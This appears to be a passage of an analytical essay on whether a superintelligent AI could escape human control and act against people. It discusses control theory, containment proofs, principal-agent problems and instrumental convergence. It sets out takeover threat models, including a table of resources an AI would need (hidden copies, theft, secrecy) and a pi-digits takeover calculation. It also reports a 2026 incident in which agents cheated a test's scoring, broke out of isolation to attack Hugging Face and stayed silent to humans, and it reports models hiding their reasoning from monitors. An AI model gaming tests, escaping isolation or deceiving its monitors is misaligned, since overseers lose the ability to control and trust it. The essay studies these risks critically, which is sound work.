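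These experiments are good evidence that a much more capable system can still be beaten. People would also have some of the attacker's advantages over an AI system, since its developer can copy it, pause it and test it as often as necessary. But they would have to find its weak spots in advance, because a real conflict might not allow thousands of attempts. An AI system could use the same method against people, since talking to millions of them, or studying the software that monitors it, would give it a lot of practice at finding weak spots.

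### Small forces that took empires

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels for the risks of superintelligence, lists many cases in which a small group took control of a much larger society. Its most striking examples are the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas. The essay acknowledges that local allies, civil war and disease played a part, but still treats the conquests as victories for planning and coordination.

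Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. In 1520, the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. Later that year, smallpox swept through the city and killed the new emperor. When Cortés besieged it in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other peoples who wanted to end Aztec rule. Nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed to his victory. But the Spaniards had much the same steel, horses and cunning when they lost the city in 1520 as when they retook it in 1521, after the epidemic and with a far larger alliance.

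Francisco Pizarro's success owed much to a single bold move. In 1532, he and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, and for months the empire's officials obeyed the captive emperor's orders. But Atahualpa had only just won a civil war, which followed the previous emperor's death, probably in an epidemic. Pizarro also gained local allies as he advanced. The Incas' strict hierarchy helped him too, because whoever held the emperor could command much of the state.

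The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, but they had better weapons, ships, a written record of earlier conquests and immunity to diseases that were new to their opponents. We can therefore learn little from these conquests about intelligence in the narrow sense, but they show that a modest lead in technology and organisation can overcome an enormous difference in numbers if the larger side is divided. An AI system could plausibly have such a lead. However, it could not count on an epidemic to weaken its opponents, and its allies would have to be people who expected to gain by helping it or who did not know what they were helping.

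The list also contains only successes. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men carrying the same sort of weapons as Cortés's men. Four members of the expedition reached Mexico City eight years later. In much of tropical Africa, disease kept European armies near the coast for centuries. A fair estimate of how often small forces win would need to include failures like these, and nobody appears to have made one with AI in mind.

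The British East India Company may be the closest parallel, because Indian rulers let it in as a trader rather than facing it as an invader. Over time it acquired an army, the right to collect taxes and finally a government. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 of its troops, most of them Indian, defeated a force of perhaps 50,000. The Company had secretly promised the throne to one of the enemy's commanders, who kept his soldiers out of the fight.

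In the Company's early decades, local rulers could have thrown it out, but they found its trade too useful. Similarly, an AI company's customers may keep giving a profitable system more access long after it has become risky. But the Company took more than a century to become a ruler, and its intentions were fairly clear by the end. A rise this gradual gives people many chances to act, even if they fail to use them.

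### Does long-range strategy reward intelligence?

These parallels all assume that the more intelligent side can plan further ahead. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that planning further ahead would help an AI system much. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but argue that it would not win a struggle for control because it would face people with AI tools of their own.

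Some researchers distinguish between AI systems with short-term goals and those with long-term goals. A short-term goal is to produce something that people can judge when it is finished, such as a program or a plan for a bridge. A long-term goal might be to make a company as valuable as possible in ten years, or to take over the world. The researchers argue that because people will have short-term systems to help them, powerful systems with long-term goals could take over only if they were far more useful than the short-term kind. Otherwise, people with good tools could keep up.

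Barak and Edelman give two main reasons to think that people could keep control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves. First, forecasts become less accurate further into the future, as weather forecasts do. If this is also true of business and politics, a brilliant planner gains a large advantage over the next few weeks but very little over the next ten years. Second, an answer is usually easier to check than to find. An AI adviser could explain a clever plan step by step, and its human boss could judge each step. A plan without an explanation would require blind trust, and they doubt that a sensible company board would give it.

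They ask readers to imagine two rival firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect AI engineers to have a huge advantage over human engineers, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one.

Some of the Swedish test scores cited for different jobs suggest that intelligence does help with long-range planning. Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees had an average score of 5.8. The average was 6.2 for firms with 25 to 249 employees and 6.7 for larger ones, almost the same as for lawyers and judges. This interpretation assumes that running a large company demands more long-range planning than running a small one.

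One of Barak and Edelman's readers also questions their sharp distinction between short-term and long-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton set out a programme to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed it. A good software engineer plans for years of later changes. AI systems that do such work well will therefore need some skill at long-term planning, whether or not anyone wants them to have it.

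An AI system could seek power through many short steps, such as earning money, breaking into a computer or winning over an official, without relying on a ten-year forecast. Each step would leave it better placed for the next. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at this sort of task. Good investors similarly compound small advantages without being able to predict share prices ten years ahead.

The essay is also dated in one respect. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model, and noted that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. They expected developers to rely on short-term training, such as predicting the next word, which would give systems little reason to form long-term goals. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, and they train systems on longer tasks because customers will pay to have such tasks done. This weakens the prediction that powerful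 AI will mostly have short-term goals, but it doesn't refute the point about forecasts.

The best argument that greater intelligence would not necessarily give an AI system power over people is that people would have AI tools too. In a world with many AI systems, one that tried to seize power would face others with similar abilities, even if the people in charge of them were much less capable. How much this helps depends on whether those other systems do what people want. If they came from the same developer as the first system and shared its flaws, they might not protect people well.

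In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues, like Vinding, that human power comes more from shared knowledge and cooperation than from individual intelligence, so a system that outperformed any one person might still be no match for humanity. This is a good objection to worrying about the first AGI on its own, but a much weaker one to worrying about millions of copies that cooperate closely, or about a superintelligence, which by definition could outperform large groups of experts.

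Grace also argues that people with AI tools may do about as well as AI agents, and that people will be reluctant to trust agents whose aims conflict with theirs. But a human manager slows work down, so a firm that removes the manager may outcompete one that doesn't. Distrust is a disadvantage only for a system that people know to be untrustworthy, so it would not hold back one that has behaved well so far.

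Her comparison with corporations is harder to answer. A large corporation can do far more than any individual and often pursues goals that conflict with the public's, so the argument for AI takeover seems to imply that corporations should already have taken over. They have not, partly because they are made of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents and go to work for a rival. Corporations are also limited by how fast their staff can think, and they cannot copy their best employees. Most of these limits would not apply to an AI system. But corporations show that laws and competitors can restrain an actor far more capable than any single person if it depends on the society around it.

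### What an AI system would need at the start

How much power a system could gain therefore depends on what it starts with. It would need at least some of the following:

| Need | Why | How it might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that stay on | It stops when they do | Copies on machines that its developer doesn't control |
| A way to act | Plans alone change nothing | Internet access, passwords, people who follow its advice |
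| Money | It pays for computers, services and labour | Paid work, trading, theft |
| Physical labour | Chips and power stations need building and repair | Employees, robots, governments or companies as allies |
| Time | Its position is weakest at the beginning | Secrecy, or usefulness |

An AI system would not need every resource at once, because it could exchange some for others. Money buys computing power, for instance, and people who trust a system may give it a password. In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had spread through ordinary networks to an Iranian nuclear site, where it damaged centrifuges while feeding false readings to the operators. It could do this without a body or staff on the site because it could reach the machines that controlled the equipment. Its creators also needed detailed knowledge of that equipment and, almost certainly, the resources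 of a state.

Cutting a system off from the internet removes most but not all of its options. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that even a system that only answers questions can act on the world by choosing answers that lead people to further its goals. Such a system has little influence if its users check its advice or ask several independent systems, but a great deal if thousands of engineers run its code without reading it.

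People may be reluctant to remove a system that they have come to depend on. OpenAI's board had full authority to dismiss Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* recounts that more than 90% of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. His return did not require outwitting anyone. A hospital network or an army that could no longer work without an AI system would be in a similar position to the board, even if everyone agreed that the system had become dangerous.

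The more intelligent party therefore does not always end up with the power. Chimpanzees have not mastered leopards, a near-beginner can beat the chess engine Leela if Leela starts with few enough pieces, and Cortés was driven out of Tenochtitlan before he conquered it. The evidence better fits a weaker rule, that a large capability gap lets a party turn a small foothold into a large one unless its opponents notice and can still take the foothold away. A superintelligence on an isolated computer, with careful people checking its few outputs, would start with almost no foothold. If a company had connected it to customers' networks, given it a budget and copied it across several data centres, it would start with a far larger foothold than Cortés had.

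## Whether the less capable can control the more capable

People would start with all the control, because they own the data centres, run the training and decide what a system can connect to. Premise (5) is therefore also a claim that people would lose that control to something far more capable, however carefully they began.

### What control is

Control is people's lasting ability to direct and stop a system, whatever its aims. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, says people must be able to follow what the system is doing and why, change its goals and what it can do, refuse a decision, and switch it off.

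Control is different from alignment. Aguirre points out that parents usually want what is good for their children, but the children don't control them. An employee may disagree with the boss about nearly everything and still do as the boss says. A superintelligence could be like the parent, in which case people might be safe without being in control.

Understanding a system helps people to control it, but they can have either without the other. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot prevent it, and most drivers can control a car though they could not explain how its engine works. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes control from comprehension and instruction, and describes it as the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when the other two have failed. Unplugging the machine is the clearest example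 because it overrides every other instruction.

People can also control a system that would beat them in a contest. Hardly anyone can beat the chess engine Leela from an equal start, but anyone sitting at the computer can close the program. Conversely, the people who learned to beat the Go program KataGo had no control over it. A system's superior ability threatens human control only if the system can use that ability to resist being shut down.

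*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control more broadly, as people's ability to set goals and get what they want, whether or not they command any particular machine. By that definition, AI far below superintelligence can already take some control away from people. This is a real concern, but control in this sense is closer to power than to the control in premise (5), since a worker can lose influence over her life to a machine that her employer controls perfectly.

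People who rely on intervening to control an AI system need enough information to notice a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists these conditions and notes that depending on a system can make it harder to stop, even if an organisation keeps the formal authority to shut it down. Limits on permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can provide some of the control, so people don't have to approve every action.

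### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's *Control Inversion*, which the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025, makes a detailed case that control would fail. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises its thesis in *Import AI 435* (2025) as a warning that increasingly capable AI will absorb power from people instead of granting it to them. He found the central analogy "quite persuasive".

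In an analogy about speed, a chief executive lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff live through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If they waited for her before every decision, the company would get very little done. So they write policies that let them decide without her, interpret her old instructions as best they can and bring her only summaries. She controls less of the company each time she wakes up, even though nobody rebels and everyone may mean well.

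Aguirre gives a smaller example in the Clearer Thinking interview. Suppose someone who works a thousand times faster than his boss has to invent a fusion reactor, and doesn't know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. If the boss takes an hour to answer, the inventor would experience a wait of about six weeks, so he will probably just choose for himself.

Aguirre next argues that even with unlimited time, the chief executive would have to judge plans too complex for her to follow. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, he compares her to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's bylaws could require it to do what the fern wants, but a fern and a car company differ so much that the rule would be meaningless. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics. In his rough version, a controller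 needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary.

The last step is conflict, which arises if the system's aims differ from people's. People would then be struggling for control against a faster and more strategic opponent, which *Control Inversion* calls "a losing proposition regardless of initial constraints". Competition makes this worse by pushing managers to hand over more and more decisions. As the system's advice keeps turning out well, their job eventually becomes clicking "yes, go ahead".

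The argument from speed is incomplete because a developer can pause an AI system, which nobody can do to a company's staff. If the system has to stop after each stage of its work until someone has checked it, the checker sets the pace. But a system that works for one minute and then waits 49 minutes for approval is idle 98% of the time. Speed therefore doesn't make control impossible, but keeping control can mean losing much of the work the system could do. This part of the argument depends on whether companies and governments would accept that loss while their rivals did not.

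Ashby's law does not settle the matter either. In its simplest form, a controller faces $D$ possible disturbances and has $R$ possible responses. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, the number of outcomes $O$ that the controller has to put up with is at least

$$O \geq \frac{D}{R}$$

A controller with 10 responses to 100 disturbances cannot narrow the outcomes to fewer than 10. This limit matters much less if the controller would accept any of a thousand outcomes than if it needs one exact outcome. A thermostat has only two settings, on and off, but it can keep a room comfortable without directing individual air molecules. Similarly, people don't need to choose every action a superintelligence takes. An off switch, which also has only two settings, would be enough if everything dangerous the system could do depended on the computers the switch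 turns off.

The air a thermostat controls has no aims of its own, but an AI system trying to escape human control would search for a disturbance that people had no response to, such as a copy of itself on a computer they didn't know about. A system's complexity is therefore most dangerous when its aims conflict with those of the people controlling it.

The phrase "regardless of initial constraints" is too strong, since a large enough handicap let even weak players beat the chess engine Leela.

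Developers hope to use each generation of AI to help them oversee the next. Aguirre answers with another story about the fern, in which it charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will do what the fern wants only to the extent that its board happens to care about ferns.

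Long chains of delegation sometimes work. A pensioner who knows nothing about cars can receive dividends from General Motors shares because auditors, courts and other shareholders check the people who run the company. A fern could not rely on such a chain because it cannot check anything. People are better placed than the fern because they can test an AI system, read some of its work and switch it off, but weaker overseers generally do worse as the capability gap grows.

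### A theorem about every possible program

Aguirre writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact". *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) tries to prove mathematically that such control is impossible. It received a lot of press attention when a journal published it in 2021.

They treat a superintelligent machine as a program that takes in data about the world and acts on it. The machine is "containable" if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it run otherwise. That requires a checker that can look at any program and its data and always correctly answer "harmful" or "harmless". The proof shows that no such checker can exist:

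1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists.
2. Take any program at all, and write a new one that first runs it in isolation and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful if the original program eventually stops, and harmless if it runs forever.
4. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether the original one ever stops.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work this out for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

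Alfonseca and colleagues connect these steps to intelligence only by further assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any data.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge accepts the theorem but not the conclusion. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers only have to judge the program they are building, not every possible program. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers have proved that particular operating systems work as intended. A developer could in principle design an AI system that never runs arbitrary programs.

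Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They argued that such proofs work only for restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence, they said, would need the whole state of the world as input to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. That may be true, but it is a claim about which machines would be useful, and the theorem does not support it.

One of their own examples now supports the reply. They described "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. At the time, nobody could prove that about 40 programs with five internal states would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. No general method exists for deciding whether a program will stop, but people have now decided it for every program of that size.

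The theorem also applies only to a checker that must never block a harmless program. If the checker can return "not sure" and keep the machine switched off, the contradiction disappears. People would lose some useful work but keep control. The theorem applies to an ordinary laptop too, since one with unlimited memory could run any program. People control laptops well enough, so the proof cannot show that greater capability makes control impossible.

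Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the same mathematics to alignment in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. No test can establish whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but developers could build provably aligned systems from parts they have already proved aligned. The paper also calls for a guarantee that every such system stops after a finite number of steps.

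Developers do not build today's leading models this way, and nobody has proved anything so general about them. CSER itself warns that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice even if predictable in principle.

A system can be easier to control even without a mathematical proof that it is safe. Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, even if it has incentives to resist. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats making a system corrigible when it is capable enough to resist as an open problem.

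### Armies that obey

The stronger party does not always control the weaker one. Most governments could not defeat their own armies, but generals in a democracy still take orders from ministers who may have no military experience and no weapons.

Part of the explanation is that a coup requires many people to act together, and each of them can refuse. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Soldiers also have families among the people they would rule, and they depend on civilians for pay, food and fuel. Some governments keep rival forces or move officers around so that no commander builds a personal following.

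The safeguards that keep militaries under civilian control often fail. There have been hundreds of attempted coups since 1950, and about half succeeded. Civilian control depends on particular institutions, and countries without them can't count on it.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that a large enough strategic edge makes formal checks and balances irrelevant. Force alone does not always give such an edge, since some civilian governments control armies that could overthrow them. But generals are not much more intelligent than ministers, so this comparison covers only a gap in force. A minister knows roughly what a coup would look like and whom to ask about it, but might not know either about a superintelligence's plan.

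An army of copies would also lack the variety that protected the Russian parliament. If every soldier had the same mind and one was willing to fire, they all might be. Over three days, crowds had time to gather and commanders had time to hesitate, but an army that thought fifty times faster would have had the equivalent of five months to adapt its plans. A government would find it much harder to disband an army that also ran the banks and hospitals.

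People could copy some of the safeguards, for instance by using systems from different developers and giving no single system access to everything. But they would have to build this variety deliberately, whereas an army gets much of it just by recruiting people.

### Hiring someone who knows more

People routinely employ experts whose work they cannot judge. A patient cannot tell whether the surgeon chose the best operation, and a shareholder doesn't know what the managers do each day. Economists call the employer the principal and the expert the agent (a narrower sense of "agent" than in AI research), and study how the principal can get good work from someone with more information and different interests.

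They measure part of the cost as an "agency rent", which is what the agent gains beyond the minimum needed to make the job worth taking. Suppose a homeowner hires a roofer. Careful work costs the roofer $100 of extra effort and gives a 90% chance that the roof stays dry through its first winter. She can't see how he works, so she pays him a bonus if the roof is dry. If careless work has a chance $q$ of staying dry, she has to pay a bonus $b$ large enough that

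$$0.9b - 100 \geq qb$$

The smallest bonus that works is $100/(0.9 - q)$:

| Chance that careless work passes | Smallest bonus | Roofer's average gain after paying for the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $250 | $125 |
| 80% | $1,000 | $800 |

When the first winter becomes a poorer test of the roofer's work, his rent rises more than sixfold. If the test becomes poor enough, she would do better to pay no bonus and accept careless work. The example assumes that she cannot fine him, since the threat of a large fine could replace the bonus.

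In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that a scenario from the AI researcher Paul Christiano does not fit this research on agents who fail their principals. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy until many of them fail together and people cannot recover. An automated corporation, for example, "may just take the money and run".

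*And the AI would have got away with it too* objects that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it, as some fraudulent investors do. On this view, Hanson's reassurance depends on courts, rivals and other institutions that can detect and punish abuse. The economic models largely take those institutions for granted, but a superintelligence might be able to evade them.

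Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They concluded that the literature's findings do not transfer easily to AI, because its models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and small changes in their assumptions can change the results. Rents are also too narrow a measure, since the feared outcome is much worse than overpaying an agent. They still thought that extending the models could be useful, because rents are one way for AI agents to accumulate wealth and influence.

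The ordinary remedies for agency problems work less well when the agents are copies of the same AI system. A homeowner who doubts her roofer can get a second opinion, but it is of little use if the second roofer has the same training, habits and blind spots. If the work goes fifty times faster, every house on the street may have a new roof before any of the roofs has been through a winter. And she can't credibly threaten to hire someone else if nobody else can do the job.

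The problem remains when AI systems act as supervisors. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and conflicting aims arise between AI systems as well as between a system and its user. A human manager with an AI supervisor and ten AI workers still has to check whether the supervisor is reporting honestly. This may be easier than checking all ten workers, especially if the supervisor has different flaws from theirs.

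### Power that people grant

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect control to last. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the danger lies in the power people give an AI system, and that people can decide how much to give. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are still tools, and argue that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

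This makes control partly an ordinary engineering problem. A company can give each program only the permissions its job requires, keep records of what it does and install automatic cut-offs. It can also take its time. Narayanan stresses in his slides on the subject that there is a big gap between an AI model and a useful product, and that technologies spread through society in stages. He and Kapoor published a companion guide to the argument in September 2025.

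*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simulation. Compulsory approvals disproportionately reduced the advantage of the most intelligent agents, because these agents wasted little time to begin with. Suppose a human team needs 100 days to work out how to do something and a superintelligence needs one, which makes it 100 times faster. If both also have to wait 30 days for permission, they take 130 days and 31 days, so the superintelligence is only about four times faster. This example assumes that the superintelligence waits for permission, but approvals would not slow down a system that can get around them.

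Automatic cut-offs are a good answer to the problem of the slow chief executive, since they can work as fast as the system they limit. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% during most of the trading day. No one has to notice the fall in time, and the pause gives people time to think. But cut-offs need a clear trigger. A 7% fall is easy to define, while a superintelligence might do harm that nobody had thought to measure.

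Dependence is a more serious problem for this argument. A city cannot go without electricity or water as easily as investors can go without trading for a quarter of an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people decide how much power to give a system, but thousands of companies would make that decision separately, each for its own good reasons. If they all used copies of one model, that model could end up with far more power than anyone meant to give it.

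*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow effects would not show that AI is a normal technology, because effects that arrive gradually at first may not stay gradual or resemble those of earlier tools. This is a fair objection to forecasting from history, but not to limiting what AI systems are permitted to do, which would be sensible whether or not AI is a normal technology.

### Whether copies would act as one

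Second opinions, AI supervisors and soldiers who refuse orders are all less effective safeguards if copies of an AI system act together. Contributors to online forums such as LessWrong disagree about whether the copies would do so.

One side argues that copies of an AI system share the tendencies they learned in training. If one copy would deceive its supervisors in a certain situation, the others probably would too, and each could count on this without asking, with more certainty than human conspirators can have about one another.

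The other side replies that copies can have the same mind and still want different things. If two copies of an AI lawyer represent opposite sides in a lawsuit, each tries to defeat the other. An aim such as "raise my own score" refers to a different score for each copy. Copies also receive different instructions and information, so they may disagree about what to do even when they want the same result.

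Copies of an AI system can defeat supervision without acting together. If a thousand copies all miss the same security flaw, using one copy to check another's work will not find it, even though none of them is conspiring. Acting together on a complicated plan is harder because it requires compatible aims and usually some way to communicate, and developers can try to prevent both.

In July 2026, developers got an unplanned test of this when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills in separate, isolated environments. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

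About 1,200 agents used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. According to Greenblatt's summary, they found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They cooperated without being instructed to, though they weren't trying to take over anything.

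*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that presents the investigators' data, counts at least 20 agents that explicitly questioned whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. In response, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on LessWrong suggested that people should honour that agent by name. Three agents considered warning a human, but the investigators found no evidence that any agent did.

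If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that all would stay silent, as they did, would have been about 1 in 170,000. But they were not independent, because they could read the same messages, and that makes it difficult to rely on one honest copy to report the others. The incident supports a position between the two sides of the forum dispute, because the copies did not act as one but were alike enough that a few doubters made no difference.

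### What the 2026 record says about control

OpenAI meant to isolate its agents during the test but failed. It kept some control, since it still had the computers and outside investigators could later read the agents' reasoning. The agents were far from superintelligent, so the incident is weak evidence about what would happen with a vast capability gap. But it does show that people can lose some control well before such a gap exists, through ordinary weaknesses in a test that ran faster than people were checking it.

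Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably respond that better security would have prevented the attack. But OpenAI is a leading AI developer, was testing for dangerous skills and had strong reasons to keep the agents isolated. Companies with less expertise would presumably make similar mistakes. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

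The investigation had limits. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no further information important to their conclusions. A LessWrong reader still criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms of access and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral body with the powers of American plane crash investigators.

In November 2026, Axios reported that some of the people closest to the newest models were losing confidence in their ability to control them. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix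 this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, those people would lack the information they need to notice a problem. One researcher expected models that were really smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully", which would make many existing safety methods useless.

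These accounts come from anonymous staff, and the companies have not published the tests behind them. A model could also be "too unsafe to release" because of the risk of misuse rather than loss of control. For example, a company might hold back an obedient model that criminals could use to break into computers. But the sources specifically mentioned containment and control, and they were describing models that had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

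OpenAI and Anthropic both told Axios they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI has adopted new safety requirements that could delay its models, and Anthropic said it had already delayed part of one recent model's training to improve security. Developers still have some control, because they can limit a model by not releasing it.

Staff at both companies have discussed keeping future models for internal use. Fewer people could then misuse a model, and fewer outside systems would be connected to it. But as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A developer that uses its strongest model to write code and do research gives that model access to some of the most sensitive computers in the industry, and would fall behind its competitors if it switched the model off.

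## Whether such a system would act against people

A system beyond human control harms people only if it does something they don't want. According to premise (6), it would do so, because it would reshape the world without regard for them. Leahy and colleagues attribute the danger to people's powerlessness and the system's indifference, not to malice. But saying that a system would be indifferent is also a claim about what it wants, and the argument is incomplete without some reason to believe that claim.

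### Why power is not enough

A system far more capable than its developers might want, above everything else, to let them correct it. It would be able to stop them from switching it off but would not want to. It would report its own faults and warn them about any plan that might leave them unable to change their minds. People would still be in control, even though the capability gap would be as wide as premise (4) requires.

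Aguirre's slow chief executive loses control of her company even though her staff may all mean well. This seems to be a counterexample, but staff who cared enough about her authority would wait for her, however much the delay hurt the company.

A reader of Leahy and colleagues' summary objected to the distinction between indifference and malice, arguing that bank robbers usually want money, not to hurt anyone, but nobody would call them "non-hostile but misaligned". The reader also saw no reason why a system whose goals centred on protecting certain people would suddenly turn on them. This second objection is more important because it concerns where the harmful goals would come from. Linch's *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* states the missing premise that many future systems will pursue goals in the real world, and that developers can neither specify what those systems will want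 nor verify what they will do.

### Almost any goal, but similar means

Defenders of the premise usually rely on two theses that Nick Bostrom named. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. As the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow explains it in *Instrumental Divergence*, an AI could be as intelligent as you like and still want only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

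The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that bad goals are likely. It is equally compatible with a superintelligence that wants to accept correction. It removes only one reason for reassurance, the hope that any sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is right and then do it. People, for example, can understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

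The instrumental convergence thesis is that most goals are easier to achieve with the same few means. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power. If the thesis is true, people could predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

However, a means can help achieve a goal without being worth the effort of getting it. A spare kilogram of iron slightly improves the odds of success for almost any building project, but few builders would go out of their way to get it. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

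### A system that wants digits of pi

Suppose a superintelligent agent wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible, and wants nothing else. Its reasoning might go like this:

1. It can calculate only while it is running, so a shutdown would cost it digits.
2. If its developer retrained it to forecast the weather, it would stop calculating. It therefore has a reason to keep its present goal.
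3. Ten times as many computers would produce roughly ten times as many digits, so it has a reason to get more of them.
4. People own those computers, want them for other purposes and can switch the agent off.
5. As long as it needs people to run the power stations and repair the machines, its best plan is to behave well.
6. Once it could replace them, nothing in its goal would give it a reason to go on sharing.

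At no point does the agent dislike anyone. Whether it acts on this reasoning depends on its chances. Suppose it can expect to calculate $D$ digits if it obeys. If it tries to seize the world's computers, it succeeds with probability $p$ and calculates $1000D$ digits. If it fails, people switch it off at once and it calculates none. The attempt is worthwhile if

$$1000\,p\,D > D$$

so a chance of success above 0.1% is enough. Small changes to the goal make an enormous difference:

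| What the agent wants | What it gets by obeying | Chance of success that makes a takeover worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| As many digits as possible | $D$ digits | Above 0.1% |
| The first trillion digits | A 99% chance of finishing | Above 99% |
| Only the digits that people freely ask for | Everything it wants | None |

An agent with the modest goal in the second row would normally leave people alone. But if it were almost certain to win, it might seize the computers to remove the last 1% of doubt. The third goal is safe only if the agent understands "freely" as people do. Otherwise, it could manipulate them into asking for more digits.

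Gallow gives an example of a goal that the usual means, such as developing new technology or hoarding resources, would not help an agent achieve. The agent wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to do either would delay it.

### Gallow's lottery of desires

Because anyone can pick a goal that supports instrumental convergence, or one that doesn't, Gallow considers all possible goals at once. He imagines a perfectly rational agent that assigns each possible future a random value, independent of the others, and works out which actions such an agent is more likely to choose.

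When an agent with random desires makes a single choice between two actions, its desires are equally likely to make either action the better one. This is true even if one action is to carry on calculating π and the other is to turn humanity into computers. For instance, the agent might prefer not to interrupt its calculations.

Gallow does find three biases when there are more options or a series of choices:

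- The agent favours actions with more certain results. The value of a gamble is an average of several outcomes, so it is seldom extreme, while the best option on a list usually is. In one of his illustrations, the agent chooses the most certain of three actions 38% of the time and the least certain 29% of the time.
- It favours actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose a game offers a different prize each day for 100 days and ends as soon as the agent takes one. The agent takes the first prize only if it likes that prize best, so there is a 99% chance that it waits.
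- It tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between two outcomes, or adopt new ones that will lead it to a third outcome. If each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. The biases can be strong, since 99% is close to certainty, but the inference from them to an attack on people is weak. For example, a bias towards more choices can favour risking death. If an agent could play Russian roulette and, if it lived, choose whether to play again, it would be more likely to start playing than to take a safe option that ended the game. Killing everyone might also reduce the agent's choices, because people's actions keep giving it new decisions to make. An attack could also be a gamble, because its outcome would depend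 on how people responded.

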